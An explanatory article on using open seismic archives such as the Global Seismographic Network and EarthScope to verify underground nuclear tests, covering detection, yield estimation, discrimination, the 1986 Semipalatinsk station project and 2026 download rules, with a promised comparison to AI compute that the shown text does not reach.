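# Open seismic networks and the independent verification of nuclear tests, with a comparison to AI compute

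## How seismic recordings reveal an underground nuclear test

Seismologists detect and study underground nuclear tests by recording the vibrations they send into the Earth. Governments began doing this in the 1950s to gather intelligence. University seismologists now do a good deal of this work openly, because many of the instruments that pick up tests are there to record earthquakes, and their operators publish the recordings. Outsiders can therefore check some government claims about tests. Similar checks would be useful for the very large computations that train AI models, but it is much less clear which public data would make them possible.

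In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and every known test since a Chinese atmospheric explosion in 1980 has taken place underground. Seismology is the most effective technology available for monitoring underground tests, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review from the US National Academies. But earthquakes and mining blasts also produce seismic signals. More than 600 earthquakes a day appear in an international summary report, and the mining industry sets off several million tons of chemical explosive a year. An analyst has to detect a signal among all these, locate its source, decide whether an explosion caused it, and estimate the size of the explosion.

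### Waves, distance and direction

A seismometer continuously records the motion of the ground, usually in three perpendicular directions. All later analysis starts from this record, called the waveform. P (primary) waves arrive first and push and pull the rock along their line of travel, as sound does in air. S (secondary) waves shake the rock sideways and travel about 60 percent as fast as P waves. Surface waves travel along the ground's surface.

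An explosion compresses the surrounding rock by pushing it outward in every direction at once, so it radiates mostly P waves. In an earthquake, one block of rock slips past another along a fault, which shears the rock and sends out strong S waves and surface waves. Real nuclear tests also make some S waves, although a perfectly spherical explosion in perfectly uniform rock would make none.

P waves travel faster than S waves, so the gap between their arrivals at a station gives the distance to the source. Suppose P waves cross the Earth's crust at 6 km a second and S waves at 3.6. Each kilometre then adds about 0.11 seconds to the gap, so a gap of 33 seconds puts the source about 300 km away, somewhere on a circle around the station. A second station gives a second circle, which cuts the first at two points, and a third station usually settles which point is right. In practice, a computer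 adjusts four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin) until the predicted arrival times fit the observed ones as closely as possible. The result is an ellipse within which the event probably lies. Depth also helps identify the event, since one clearly deeper than about 10 km is unlikely to be an explosion.

A single station gives a circle of possible locations and only a rough direction, based on how the ground first moves. An array gives a better direction. It is a cluster of sensors spread over a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres, and analysts calculate a wave's direction from the slightly different times at which it reaches each sensor. Adding the sensors' records together also suppresses noise, in theory by the square root of their number, so 16 sensors give a gain of four (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). But an error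 of 5 degrees in direction shifts the location by 70 km at a distance of 800 km. Adding stations on the same side of the event is of limited help, because their circles cross at a shallow angle and a small timing error shifts the estimated location a long way. The National Research Council warns of this problem for Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, where stations in southern Norway and Finland cover only a narrow range of directions.

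Even with perfect timing, wrong assumptions about wave speeds would cause errors in the estimated location. Seismologists correct for this using reference events, which are past events whose location or nature they know independently. The estimate must be fairly precise because the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which is not yet in force, limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 km in radius.

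### From magnitude to yield

The usual measure of an explosion's seismic size is the body-wave magnitude, mb. It comes from the amplitude of the P wave, corrected for distance and depth and averaged over stations, on a logarithmic scale: one unit up means ten times the amplitude. Yield is the energy of the explosion, in tons or kilotons of TNT. Years of work on the main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, produced a formula connecting the two, which Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, credit to a 1992 study by Ringdal and colleagues:

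mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y), with Y in kilotons

The formula magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y), where Y is the yield in kilotons, applies to well-coupled explosions in hard rock, meaning that the charge sits tightly enough in the rock to transfer its energy efficiently. A 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45. For the magnitude to rise by one unit, log10(Y) must rise by 1/0.75, or 1.33, which multiplies the yield by about 21. A magnitude of 5.45 therefore means roughly 21 kilotons. Yield estimates are imprecise because an error of only 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of almost two.

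The constant 4.45 applies where P waves travel well. Under Nevada they lose more energy, so the National Research Council uses 4.05 there. A magnitude of 4.45 in Nevada thus means about 3.4 kilotons instead of 1. Soft rock can also weaken the signal. In 1979 the Soviet Union set off a 0.3-kiloton explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine, and its magnitude was only 3.3. The National Research Council attributes the weak signal to the soft rock, which made the explosion look about a third as large as it would have in hard rock.

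For small events the slope is in doubt too. The figure of 0.75 reflects an engineering habit: testers buried larger devices deeper, to keep the radioactive debris in, and greater depth weakens the signal. Explosions of different sizes at the same depth follow a slope of 1. Nobody is likely to bury a 20-ton test as shallowly as the old rule would imply, so below magnitude 4 the Council switches to a slope of 1, which gives larger yields. The choice makes little difference at magnitude 4 and a great deal at magnitude 2:

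| Magnitude (mb) | Constant 4.45, slope 0.75 | Constant 4.45, slope 1 | Constant 4.05 (Nevada), slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 250 tons | 355 tons | 890 tons |
| 3.0 | 12 tons | 35 tons | 89 tons |
| 2.0 | 0.5 tons | 3.5 tons | 9 tons |

Few tests below a kiloton have known yields that could be used to check any of these columns. The slope is not settled even for Semipalatinsk. A conference paper, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), proposes mb = 4.55 + log10(Y) for one part of the site and reports a very good fit to the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. It uses newly measured magnitudes, so its formula can't simply replace the old one. Still, a yield quoted to two digits for a magnitude 3 event is suspect.

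### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The older test compares mb with the magnitude of the surface waves. At equal mb, an explosion makes weaker surface waves than a shallow earthquake. According to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), this was still the most effective screening rule at the treaty organization's data centre. The rule fails for small events, whose surface waves are lost in background noise, and it did not work well on North Korea's tests.

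For small events, analysts compare the P waves and S waves in recordings made within about 1,600 km. *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (Walter, Dodge and colleagues, 2018) compares two Nevada events of magnitude 5.7, a 1982 nuclear test and a 1993 earthquake, both recorded at the same station in Utah about 300 km away. Between 4 and 8 hertz (cycles per second), the earthquake record contains a strong late train of S-type waves that the explosion record lacks. The P/S ratio, which is the P amplitude divided by the S amplitude, measures this difference and is usually higher for explosions. At a station in northeast China, the ratio separated all six of North Korea's declared tests from the region's natural earthquakes.

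The P/S ratio works well at frequencies above about 2 hertz and much less well at lower ones, probably because of how explosions generate S waves. Early results from a series of heavily instrumented chemical explosions in Nevada suggest that at high frequencies the blast generates them by driving movement along existing cracks in the rock. At lower frequencies, P waves and surface waves scatter off irregularities near the source and turn into S waves. If scattering is more efficient at low frequencies, an explosion produces extra S waves there and begins to resemble an earthquake. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that this is not fully understood, and that the method has so far performed better than theory can explain.

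The path the waves take also changes the ratio. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) notes that amplitudes fluctuate much more at these distances than at long range because the crust and uppermost mantle are so uneven. Some paths can make an earthquake look like an explosion. In parts of the Middle East, S waves fade faster than P waves, and oceanic crust can block the late S-type waves altogether. Walter and colleagues therefore left out every path that crossed the oceanic crust of the Sea of Japan.

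There is therefore no universal cutoff above which a ratio indicates an explosion. Analysts correct for distance and absorption, then compare the new event with known explosions and earthquakes, ideally ones recorded at the same station along nearly the same path. For Novaya Zemlya, the National Research Council had five past nuclear tests and a number of local earthquakes to compare, and the two groups separate cleanly. A country that has never tested has no past nuclear explosions to use as references, though chemical explosions can partly substitute for them. EarthScope, the US university consortium that keeps the main open archive of seismic data, describes recordings of one chemical explosion in *nuclear explosion monitoring gets new dataset*. It took place in Nevada on 22 June 2019 and was recorded at distances from 10 metres to more than 250 km.

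Even with good references, the P/S ratio does not classify every event correctly. Some very deeply buried Soviet tests did not stand out by this measure. The collapse of an underground cavity after a test has a ratio like an earthquake's, though its lack of high-frequency energy distinguishes it from one. Another method reconstructs the pattern of rock deformation at the source. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* describes a statistical model of this kind, from the Australian National University and Los Alamos, that rapidly estimates the probability that an event is an explosion. But source reconstruction generally needs longer-period waves, which tend to be obscured by noise below about magnitude 3.5.

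### How small an event can a network catch?

A network's detection threshold is the smallest event it can reliably detect in a given region. The National Research Council defines reliable detection as a 90 percent chance of detection at three or more stations, which is enough stations to locate the event. By that standard, the main seismic stations of the International Monitoring System (IMS), the treaty's own network, had a threshold of magnitude 3.8 worldwide in 2007 and 3.4 in Asia, Europe and North Africa. Magnitude 3.4 corresponds to a yield of between 90 and 220 tons, depending on the geology. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty organization's public figure is more cautious, at about 500 tons.

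Detection thresholds also change from minute to minute. On a February day in 1998, four arrays in Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen could together monitor Novaya Zemlya down to about magnitude 1.8, except for some ten minutes when waves from a distant earthquake raised the limit to 3.1. These thresholds describe routine coverage. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, point out that it is easier to investigate a particular past day. The limit then depends on the available recording from the most sensitive station, whichever network it belongs to. Much of the value of open stations in disputes comes from supplying such recordings.

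A standard detector compares the average energy of the last second or so with the average over the last minute, and triggers when the ratio jumps. It takes no account of the signal's shape. Waveform cross-correlation does. The analyst takes the recording of a known event as a template, x, slides it along the new recording, y, and at each position calculates

CC = Σ(x·y) / √(Σx² · Σy²)

where the sums run over all the samples in the window. Identical shapes give 1 and unrelated ones give something near 0. Random noise agrees with the template about as often as it disagrees, so its contributions nearly cancel over a long window, while those of a buried copy of the template add up. The match can be far from perfect. When Schaff, Kim and Richards used North Korea's 2006 test as a template for its 2009 test, 2.6 km away, the coefficient peaked at only 0.2 and still stood out sharply from the background.

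Schaff and Waldhauser (2010), in *One Magnitude Unit Reduction in Detection Threshold by Cross Correlation*, searched for 5,076 catalogued earthquakes near Parkfield, California, using a few distant stations. The standard detector found 140 and the correlation detector found 1,357, with about 1.4 percent false alarms. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit decrease in magnitude, so finding ten times as many means the detection threshold is about one unit lower. The comparison slightly favors correlation because the standard detector needed three stations to agree and the correlation detector needed two, but earlier case studies had found about the same gain. For small explosions, one magnitude unit corresponds to a factor of ten in yield.

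Correlation requires the new event to lie close to the old one. Most of the matching pairs at Parkfield were less than a kilometre apart. Kitov allows several kilometres for stations at regional range and tens of kilometres for very distant ones. Correlation therefore works best at a known test site and is of little use for a first test somewhere new.

Earthquakes can also hide an explosion's signal. The 2012 review concluded that they could not do so effectively, but Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos have since tested this by scaling down records of real explosions and inserting them into earthquake records. Their correlation detector found a 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time in ordinary conditions, but only 37 percent of the time when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 km of it, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals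 from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). This is a serious correction to the 2012 conclusion for very small tests in seismically active regions. A country trying to hide a test would still have difficulty exploiting it, because it cannot schedule an earthquake.

### Muffling a test in a cavity

A country trying to hide a test can dig an underground cavity and set off the explosion inside it. If the cavity is large enough, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside, and much less goes into deforming the rock. This is called decoupling, and the decoupling factor is the factor by which it shrinks the seismic signal.

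There is little evidence from nuclear explosions on decoupling, the weakening of the seismic signal when a device is fired in a cavity. In 1966 the United States fired a 0.38-kiloton device called Sterling in a salt cavity in Mississippi left by an earlier test. The signal was about 70 times weaker than it would otherwise have been, which is the source of the often-cited factor of 70. The National Research Council objects to using this result to claim that a 70-kiloton explosion can look like a one-kiloton explosion. In 1976 the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity at Azgir in Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small for full decoupling at that yield, and the factor was only 12 to 15. For hard rock, the only evidence comes from chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons, which gave factors of 20 to 40. The Council thinks a cautious tester would count on no more than 10 to 20 there.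 Kitov gives 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-shaped cavities, which are easier to dig than spheres.

Sources disagree about whether seismic stations outside the Soviet Union detected the 1976 explosion in a cavity at Azgir. Kitov writes that the cavity hid the explosion from them. The Council reports that it was well recorded across Europe and Asia and as far away as Canada, at magnitude 4.06. The Council's account is better supported because it includes a magnitude measured by stations hundreds of kilometres outside the site.

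A fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion in salt would produce a seismic signal like that of a normal explosion of about 14 tons, near magnitude 2.6 on the slope-1 formula. With hard-rock decoupling factors of 20 to 40, the signal would match 25 to 50 tons, or magnitude 2.9 to 3.2. Good regional stations can detect events of that size in many places, but the yield may remain ambiguous. A magnitude 3.0 explosion in hard rock could be 35 tons set off normally or, in theory, about a kiloton in a cavity. High frequencies offer some help in distinguishing the two, since decoupling weakens them less. The practical difficulty of decoupling helps more, because fully decoupling one kiloton requires secretly excavating a cavity about 25 metres in radius at a depth of around a kilometre. The US allegation that China tested in June 2020 depends partly on decoupling.

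### Was it nuclear, and who has the recordings?

None of these methods shows that an explosion was nuclear. Khalturin and colleagues found no systematic difference between chemical and nuclear explosions in how strongly they can shake the ground at a given yield. The two usually differ in how they are fired. Mines fire their charges in a rapid sequence of small blasts, which breaks rock well and makes a signal 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than a single blast of the same total size. A single, fully contained chemical explosion of a kiloton is so unusual that the United States has only one comparable example, a deliberate experiment in Nevada in 1993. A magnitude 5 explosion at a known test site is therefore nuclear beyond reasonable doubt. The same inference doesn't hold at 20 tons, because anyone with a mine could fire that much chemical explosive at once.

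Proof that an explosion was nuclear comes from radioactive debris. Coyne and colleagues call it unequivocal evidence because many of the particles and gases come only from nuclear fission, and their proportions distinguish a bomb from a reactor. Xenon is the most useful of these because it reacts with almost nothing and can seep out through cracks days or weeks after the explosion. It may also stay underground, or the wind may carry it past every sampling station, so failing to detect it does not rule out a nuclear test.

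Intelligence agencies hold some of the best seismic recordings. In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center runs a monitoring system that the National Research Council judges superior to the IMS, the treaty's own system, but secrecy restricts what officials can share. The treaty organization in Vienna distributes IMS data to its member states and leaves it to them to decide whether an event was a test. Universities and geological surveys maintain open archives, most notably that of the Global Seismographic Network, which has about 150 permanent stations whose waveforms anyone may download. The holdings overlap, and 22 seismic stations serve both the American system and the IMS. After North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009, researchers used many stations outside both systems to work out new details and better locations, in some cases from data available in near real time.

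## The Global Seismographic Network and its open archive

Before the 1960s, earthquake observatories used many different instruments, and a scientist who wanted a recording from abroad usually had to write to the observatory for it. The US government wanted to get better at detecting nuclear tests, so it paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN), which installed the same instruments at stations around the world and brought their records together. The Seismological Society of America's *Global Seismology* (2025) traces today's open network back to the WWSSN. The new stations were just as useful for studying earthquakes. Alaska had a single seismic station, at Sitka, until the WWSSN opened one in Fairbanks in 1964, in time to record that year's magnitude 9.2 earthquake.

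In a WWSSN instrument, ground motion moved a coil through a magnetic field, which generated a small current. The current turned a mirror, which swept a spot of light across photographic paper. Because the design was standard, a scientist could work out how much the instrument magnified motion at each frequency and convert the trace back into ground motion. *World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network* (Peterson and Hutt, 2014) gives the formulas and calibration methods for using the old records.

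Technicians copied the paper records onto film, and any scientist could obtain copies. A data centre in Golden, Colorado, held the seismograms from 1961 onward and admitted visitors during working hours, according to a directory kept by UKSSDC, a British data centre. Staff at the US Geological Survey (USGS) have since scanned part of the film, and Legacy Seismic Data, a guide to such collections, directs users to lists of the earthquakes and stations covered. The film provides reference events from the decades when the Soviet Union and the United States tested heavily. Scientists must convert the images to numbers before they can filter or cross-correlate the records, because digital recording on a global scale began only in the 1970s.

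### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The film network had no stations in the Soviet Union, so American university scientists could study Soviet tests only from far away, which made yields hard to estimate. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. Under the Semipalatinsk formula given earlier, which has a constant of 4.45, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who applied the Nevada constant of 4.05 to the same signal would get roughly 510 kilotons and conclude that the test was more than three times the limit. The correct estimate depended on how well the rock under Kazakhstan carried P waves, which *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes as a subject of considerable controversy at the time.

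Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed putting American instruments beside the test site. *Cоветско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, reports that Adrian DeWind signed the agreement for the NRDC in Moscow on 28 May 1986. Yevgeny Velikhov represented the Soviet Academy of Sciences, of which he was a vice-president. The agreement allowed the Americans to set up three stations within 125 miles (200 km) of the Semipalatinsk site. Soviet scientists could set up three at a comparable distance from the Nevada site, on land that the US government did not own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*.

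Although the agreement was private on the American side, the Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed it on 9 July and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team. *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) also instructed the party's propaganda department to arrange an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. The American team set up its first station on 9 July as well.

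On the American side, the NRDC hired the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, part of the University of California, San Diego, to install and run the stations. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. Most of the money came from private foundations, including MacArthur and Carnegie.

The scientists first used portable surface seismometers to find quiet sites. Soviet crews then built permanent stations on granite at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, with boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to keep the sensors away from wind and surface noise. Each site had trailers for its staff and diesel generators in case the power failed. The NRDC expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site. On 21 July 1986, even the portable equipment recorded a magnitude 4.6 event 626 km away with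 clear energy up to 30 hertz, well above the frequencies needed for P/S ratios.

Both governments imposed restrictions. The Soviet Union was observing a testing moratorium when the project began, so for some months there were no Soviet tests to record. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it ordered the NRDC to switch off the equipment during each test. Soviet officials argued that the project was about verifying a test ban and did not need to estimate the yields of real tests. The two sides had agreed beforehand that the research could succeed without recording any tests. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) notes that these orders gave outsiders official notice of Soviet tests for the first time.

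The US Commerce Department quickly approved the export of the instruments, but the Reagan administration would not give Soviet scientists visas for a normal visit unless they first watched a demonstration in Nevada of CORRTEX, a method that estimates yield from a cable laid in a hole near the explosion. The Soviet government refused, and its scientists got one week in the United States, enough to choose sites on paper. American officials also told the NRDC that the visitors could not see the sites because they did not represent their government, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Work on the American stations went ahead without the Soviet scientists. By late 1987 Scripps was installing the equipment in the desert and planned to send the recordings to the Soviet Union by courier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*.

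Despite the switch-offs, the stations confirmed that P waves lose less energy under Semipalatinsk than under the Nevada test site, which supports a higher constant for Semipalatinsk and therefore smaller estimates of Soviet yields. They also recorded American tests of known yield in Nevada, which gave scientists their first unclassified measurements of how P waves weaken between the two test areas.

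In early September 1987 the teams fired three chemical explosions near the site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. They chose these sizes to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled in a cavity, assuming a decoupling factor of 50 to 100. That is about right for salt but higher than a tester could expect in hard rock. All three explosions produced strong high-frequency signals. By chance, waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand reached the instruments barely a minute before those from one of the 10-ton explosions, and the explosion was still easy to pick out because its frequencies were higher. This was an easier test than the Los Alamos masking study, which used nearby earthquakes, because high frequencies fade over long distances.

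Charles Archambeau, who led the American research, concluded that a muffled one-kiloton test near the site could be detected across more than 3 million square kilometres, roughly a circle 1,000 km in radius. The three stations were within about 200 km of the test site, so he was extrapolating a long way. Still, the recordings were the first public measurements made near the site of seismic waves from Soviet explosions whose size and time were known.

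### From a private project to a permanent network

In June 1987, before those explosions, the NRDC and the Academy had agreed on five stations more than 1,000 km from Semipalatinsk. They planned to move the three nearby stations there and add two new ones. Soviet staff would run the five stations, which could record nuclear tests, and both sides would receive all the data. One aim was to find out whether stations about 1,000 km apart could verify a ban on tests above roughly one kiloton. After the September explosions, the Soviet side expressed interest in keeping the three stations where they were and adding five new ones.

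American universities had meanwhile been planning a permanent network. They founded the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS) in 1984, and that year it published a plan for a new global network of digital stations. The Seismological Society dates the Global Seismographic Network (GSN) to 1988. Berger and colleagues had built their Kazakh stations to the 1984 plan's specifications, so the Semipalatinsk project was partly a trial of the equipment. The project also showed that the Soviet government would accept American seismometers on its territory. According to IRIS, the GSN got its first site in Russia in 1988, at Obninsk near Moscow.

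The GSN had its own sponsors and a much wider purpose than the NRDC stations, so it was not simply a continuation of them. But the same institute at Scripps runs Project IDA, which says it now operates about a third of the GSN. Kazakhstan hosts two IDA stations today, one of them at Kurchatov, the former headquarters of the Semipalatinsk test site.

By 1996 IRIS was describing its stations as a global "neighborhood watch" for nuclear tests. In *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996), a press release from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Greg van der Vink of IRIS described a regional network in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan that could detect events about one magnitude unit smaller than the treaty required, across some 10 million square kilometres. He said this made it about 20 times better in terms of yield. That figure assumes the magnitude-yield slope of 0.75, and with a slope of 1 the improvement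 is a factor of ten.

IRIS merged into the EarthScope Consortium in 2023. The GSN now has 152 stations, of which EarthScope runs 43 with NSF money and the USGS runs 96, according to the EarthScope Consortium's *National Geophysical Facility Proposal Summary* (2025). The summary assigns the other 13 to neither. Published totals vary by a station or two because stations close and move. Each station has a two-letter network code. EarthScope's stations, most of them outside the United States, use II, and the USGS runs the stations coded IU, IC and CU from its laboratory in Albuquerque. Some GSN stations also belong to the treaty's monitoring system.

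Monitoring nuclear tests is a small part of what the network is used for. Scientists have also used it to trace a week-long vibration of the whole Earth to a landslide and tsunami in Greenland, and to show that ocean waves have been shaking the seabed harder over the past 30 years. These other uses help verification because they give many countries a reason to host a station, and they keep the instruments running in years when nobody suspects a test. A station that has recorded in the same place for decades also builds up a record of past earthquakes and explosions that analysts can compare with a new event.

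### How a recording reaches a stranger

In a modern broadband seismometer, a circuit pushes on a suspended weight to keep it from moving relative to its frame. The force required shows how the ground is moving, and the instrument outputs this measurement as a voltage. At Obninsk, the main sensors stand on a pier in a vault, with thermal shielding because slow temperature changes can look like slow ground movement.

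A digitizer then measures the voltage many times a second and writes each measurement as a whole number, called a count. It can capture frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a P/S ratio measured between 4 and 8 hertz needs at least 16 samples a second. It also needs enough levels to record both faint background noise and a large earthquake. The 16-bit digitizers planned for Kazakhstan in 1986 had only 65,536 levels, so the team recorded high-gain and low-gain versions of the same signal. Newer 24-bit digitizers have almost 17 million. After an external review in 2003, the GSN replaced its recorders with a standard new model, according to IRIS's *GSN Review 2015* (2015).

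The station then has to transmit its data. Each Kazakh station produced about 6 kilobytes a second, roughly ten times what its telephone-type line could carry. So the team sent a continuous record at just two samples a second, and added the high-frequency data only when a detector triggered. But an explosion too weak to trigger the detector left no high-frequency record to examine later. GSN stations now transmit continuously over satellite links and the internet, so a scientist can go back years later with a better method, such as the correlation detector, and find an event that everyone missed.

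EarthScope archives these streams along with data from many other networks. The archive was in Seattle for years. On 21 July 2026 EarthScope switched to archiving new waveforms in Amazon's cloud, as the National Geophysical Facility had announced in *Migrating miniSEED archiving to the cloud*. It keeps backups in Amazon's deep storage and at Indiana University.

Under EarthScope's *miniSEED archiving and distribution changes* (2026), a station operator's new submission now replaces the earlier version of the same data. Operators have good reasons to resubmit, such as filling a gap left by a broken link. But two people rechecking a disputed event may get different numbers if they download the same hour of data at different times. A careful analyst therefore keeps a copy and notes the download date.

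Shared data would be of little use if each network stored it in its own format. According to IRIS's *SEED Manual V2.4*, scientists once had to do substantial work just to read one another's files, and the information needed to interpret them was sometimes missing. Several groups proposed common formats, including Project IDA in 1976, but none was generally accepted. The International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks (FDSN) eventually adopted SEED, the format described in the manual, as the standard. SEED's compact form, miniSEED, holds the counts, their times and the station codes. A second file, in StationXML format, describes the instrument.

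An analyst needs both files because a count alone does not show how fast the ground is moving. Suppose the sensor produces 1,500 volts for a ground speed of one metre a second, and the digitizer produces 400,000 counts per volt. Together they produce 600 million counts for one metre a second, so a reading of 6,000 counts means the ground is moving at 10 millionths of a metre a second. In practice, the sensitivity varies with frequency, and software corrects for this using the instrument description.

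The FDSN also sets the form of a web request, so a program written for one data centre works with little change at another. The following request appears in an error log posted by Fred (2026), in *Unable to acquire IRIS station data using SWARM*, a thread on a forum for owners of small home seismometers:

| Part of the request | Value | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Network | IU | One of the USGS parts of the GSN |
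| Station | LSZ | The station at Lusaka in Zambia |
| Location | 10 | One sensor among any others at the same site |
| Channel | BHZ | Broadband recording at a moderate sampling rate (B), high-gain seismometer (H), vertical motion (Z) |
| Start of window | 10:09:40 on 6 January 2026 | First moment wanted, in universal time |
| End of window | 10:22:41 the same day | Last moment wanted |

At 40 samples a second, this window of 13 minutes and one second contains 31,240 numbers. An analyst checking a suspected test would choose stations within about 1,600 km, request recordings of all three directions of motion, and start each window shortly before the P wave was due.

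Fred's request failed. EarthScope had moved the service to a new address five days earlier, and his program apparently did not follow the redirect. Trabant (2026) had warned in *EarthScope fdsnws-dataselect service has moved to service.earthscope.org* that this would happen with some older software. The notice also advises users to request no more than one station and 24 hours of data at a time. It mentions credentials for restricted data, since the archive holds some recordings that the networks have not made public.

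### Logins and download limits

During 2026 the NSF and EarthScope tightened access to the archive. On 1 October EarthScope announced that every download would require an account from 15 December. The National Geophysical Facility's *User authentication for NSF NGF data and product downloads* said that anyone could register and that browsing would stay open. EarthScope wanted reliable usage figures that the NSF could cite when justifying further funding. It was also worried about its cloud bills, which rise with downloads, so the facility's *NSF NGF data and product download quotas* added limits from 26 October.

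Teachers and occasional users objected to losing anonymous access, and on 2 December EarthScope partly gave way. The National Geophysical Facility's *Update to user authentication requirement and download quotas* set out the current plan:

| Period | Without an account | With a free account |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October to 14 December 2026 | 10 GB an hour, 50 GB a day | 200 GB an hour, 1,000 GB a day |
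| From 15 December 2026 | 1 GB a day | 1 TB (1,000 GB) a day |

A user who exceeds a daily limit has to wait until midnight universal time. EarthScope counts anonymous downloads by internet address, so thirty students on one campus connection would share a single limit, or about 33 megabytes each. Users can get station descriptions without logging in.

Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on the checker's goal. A station that records three directions of motion at 40 samples a second each produces about 41 megabytes a day, at four bytes a sample before compression, so one hour from all 152 GSN stations is about 260 megabytes. Anyone can still download that much anonymously and check whether an announced explosion took place, and a handful of stations is usually enough.

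Searching for unannounced events takes far more data. Ten years of recordings from ten stations come to about 1.5 terabytes. Downloading them would take two days with an account and more than four years without one, so a serious researcher will register.

In September 2026 Amazon began hosting a free copy of data from selected networks, including the II and IU parts of the GSN, with no account required and no download limit. The National Geophysical Facility's *NSF NGF data are now part of the AWS Open Data Sponsorship* does not list IC, the GSN stations in China. Someone studying a possible Chinese test can get the IC recordings from the main archive, but would need an account for a long search.

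The login rule may matter more than the volume limits. Until now, people could download years of recordings without giving a name. With accounts, EarthScope will have a record of who took large amounts of data and could more easily exclude someone if the rules ever change. Nothing suggests that it intends to exclude anyone, and its stated reasons for the rule are ordinary. But a scientist checking the claims of their own government or an unfriendly one may prefer to stay anonymous. For now, the gigabyte a day and the Amazon copy largely allow that, although EarthScope can still see the scientist's internet address.

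Other open archives are making similar changes. The NSF's ocean observatory plans to require accounts for its data, according to OOIFB's *User Accounts for Access to OOI data*, and New Zealand's GeoNet is introducing limits on how fast programs can download. Delivering open data costs money, and with cloud storage each download appears on a bill.

### Who pays, and who hosts the stations

The archive and EarthScope's GSN stations depend on one grant. The NSF awarded EarthScope $200 million over five years to run the National Geophysical Facility and completed the award in September 2025, according to an NSF (2026) newsletter. Seismology gets only part of the money, because the facility also runs a network of more than 1,100 satellite-positioning stations across the Americas, lends out portable instruments and trains students. The grant doesn't pay for the 96 GSN stations that the USGS operates,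 which have separate government funding.

So far the facility has avoided the largest cuts proposed for American science. In its *Major Facilities Overview*, part of the budget request for 2026, NSF asked for $39.0 million for the facility, down from $39.5 million in 2024. It proposed cuts of about 40 to 80 percent for its other large geoscience facilities. The request lists nuclear test monitoring, in partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, among the facility's purposes, alongside earthquake and tsunami warning. The monitoring role probably helped protect the facility from larger proposed cuts, though Congress has the final say on the budget. EarthScope's chief executive, Bendick (2025), promised in *EarthScope Consortium awarded National Geophysical Facility* that no core services would close.

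Even with flat funding, EarthScope can replace the facility's instruments only slowly. It values them at $85 million to $90 million and plans to spend about $4 million a year updating them. At that rate, replacing them all would take more than twenty years.

The stations also need the consent of their hosts, which are often government bodies. Project IDA's *Project Funding and Affiliated Organizations* lists the Russian Academy of Sciences as host of six stations, Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center as host of two and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission as host of one. These organizations provide sites and local support, and the network could not operate without them. EarthScope is still finding new hosts, and in 2024 it built a new station at Jizzax in Uzbekistan with the country's emergencies ministry.

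A host government that wanted to conceal a test could have the nearest station switched off, as the Soviet Union did in 1987. The gap would show in the public archive, but it would prove little by itself because power cuts and broken links also leave gaps. The government could not switch off stations in neighbouring countries, and those are enough to record a large test. If the test were only a few tons, though, losing the one station within 200 km could mean losing the only usable recording.

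## The test-ban treaty's monitoring data and who may see it

The treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) has stations in places the open network does not reach, and it samples the air for radioactive debris as well as recording ground motion. Most of its data goes only to governments, so scientists outside government can rarely use it to check a claim. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the IMS from Vienna. It is still a preparatory commission because the treaty is not yet in force, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a particular list. The treaty has 187 signatories.

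### Four kinds of sensor

The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table compares this plan with the number of stations that the CTBTO had certified as meeting its technical requirements, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Station type | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Ground motion, sent continuously |
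| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | Ground motion, sent when Vienna asks for it |
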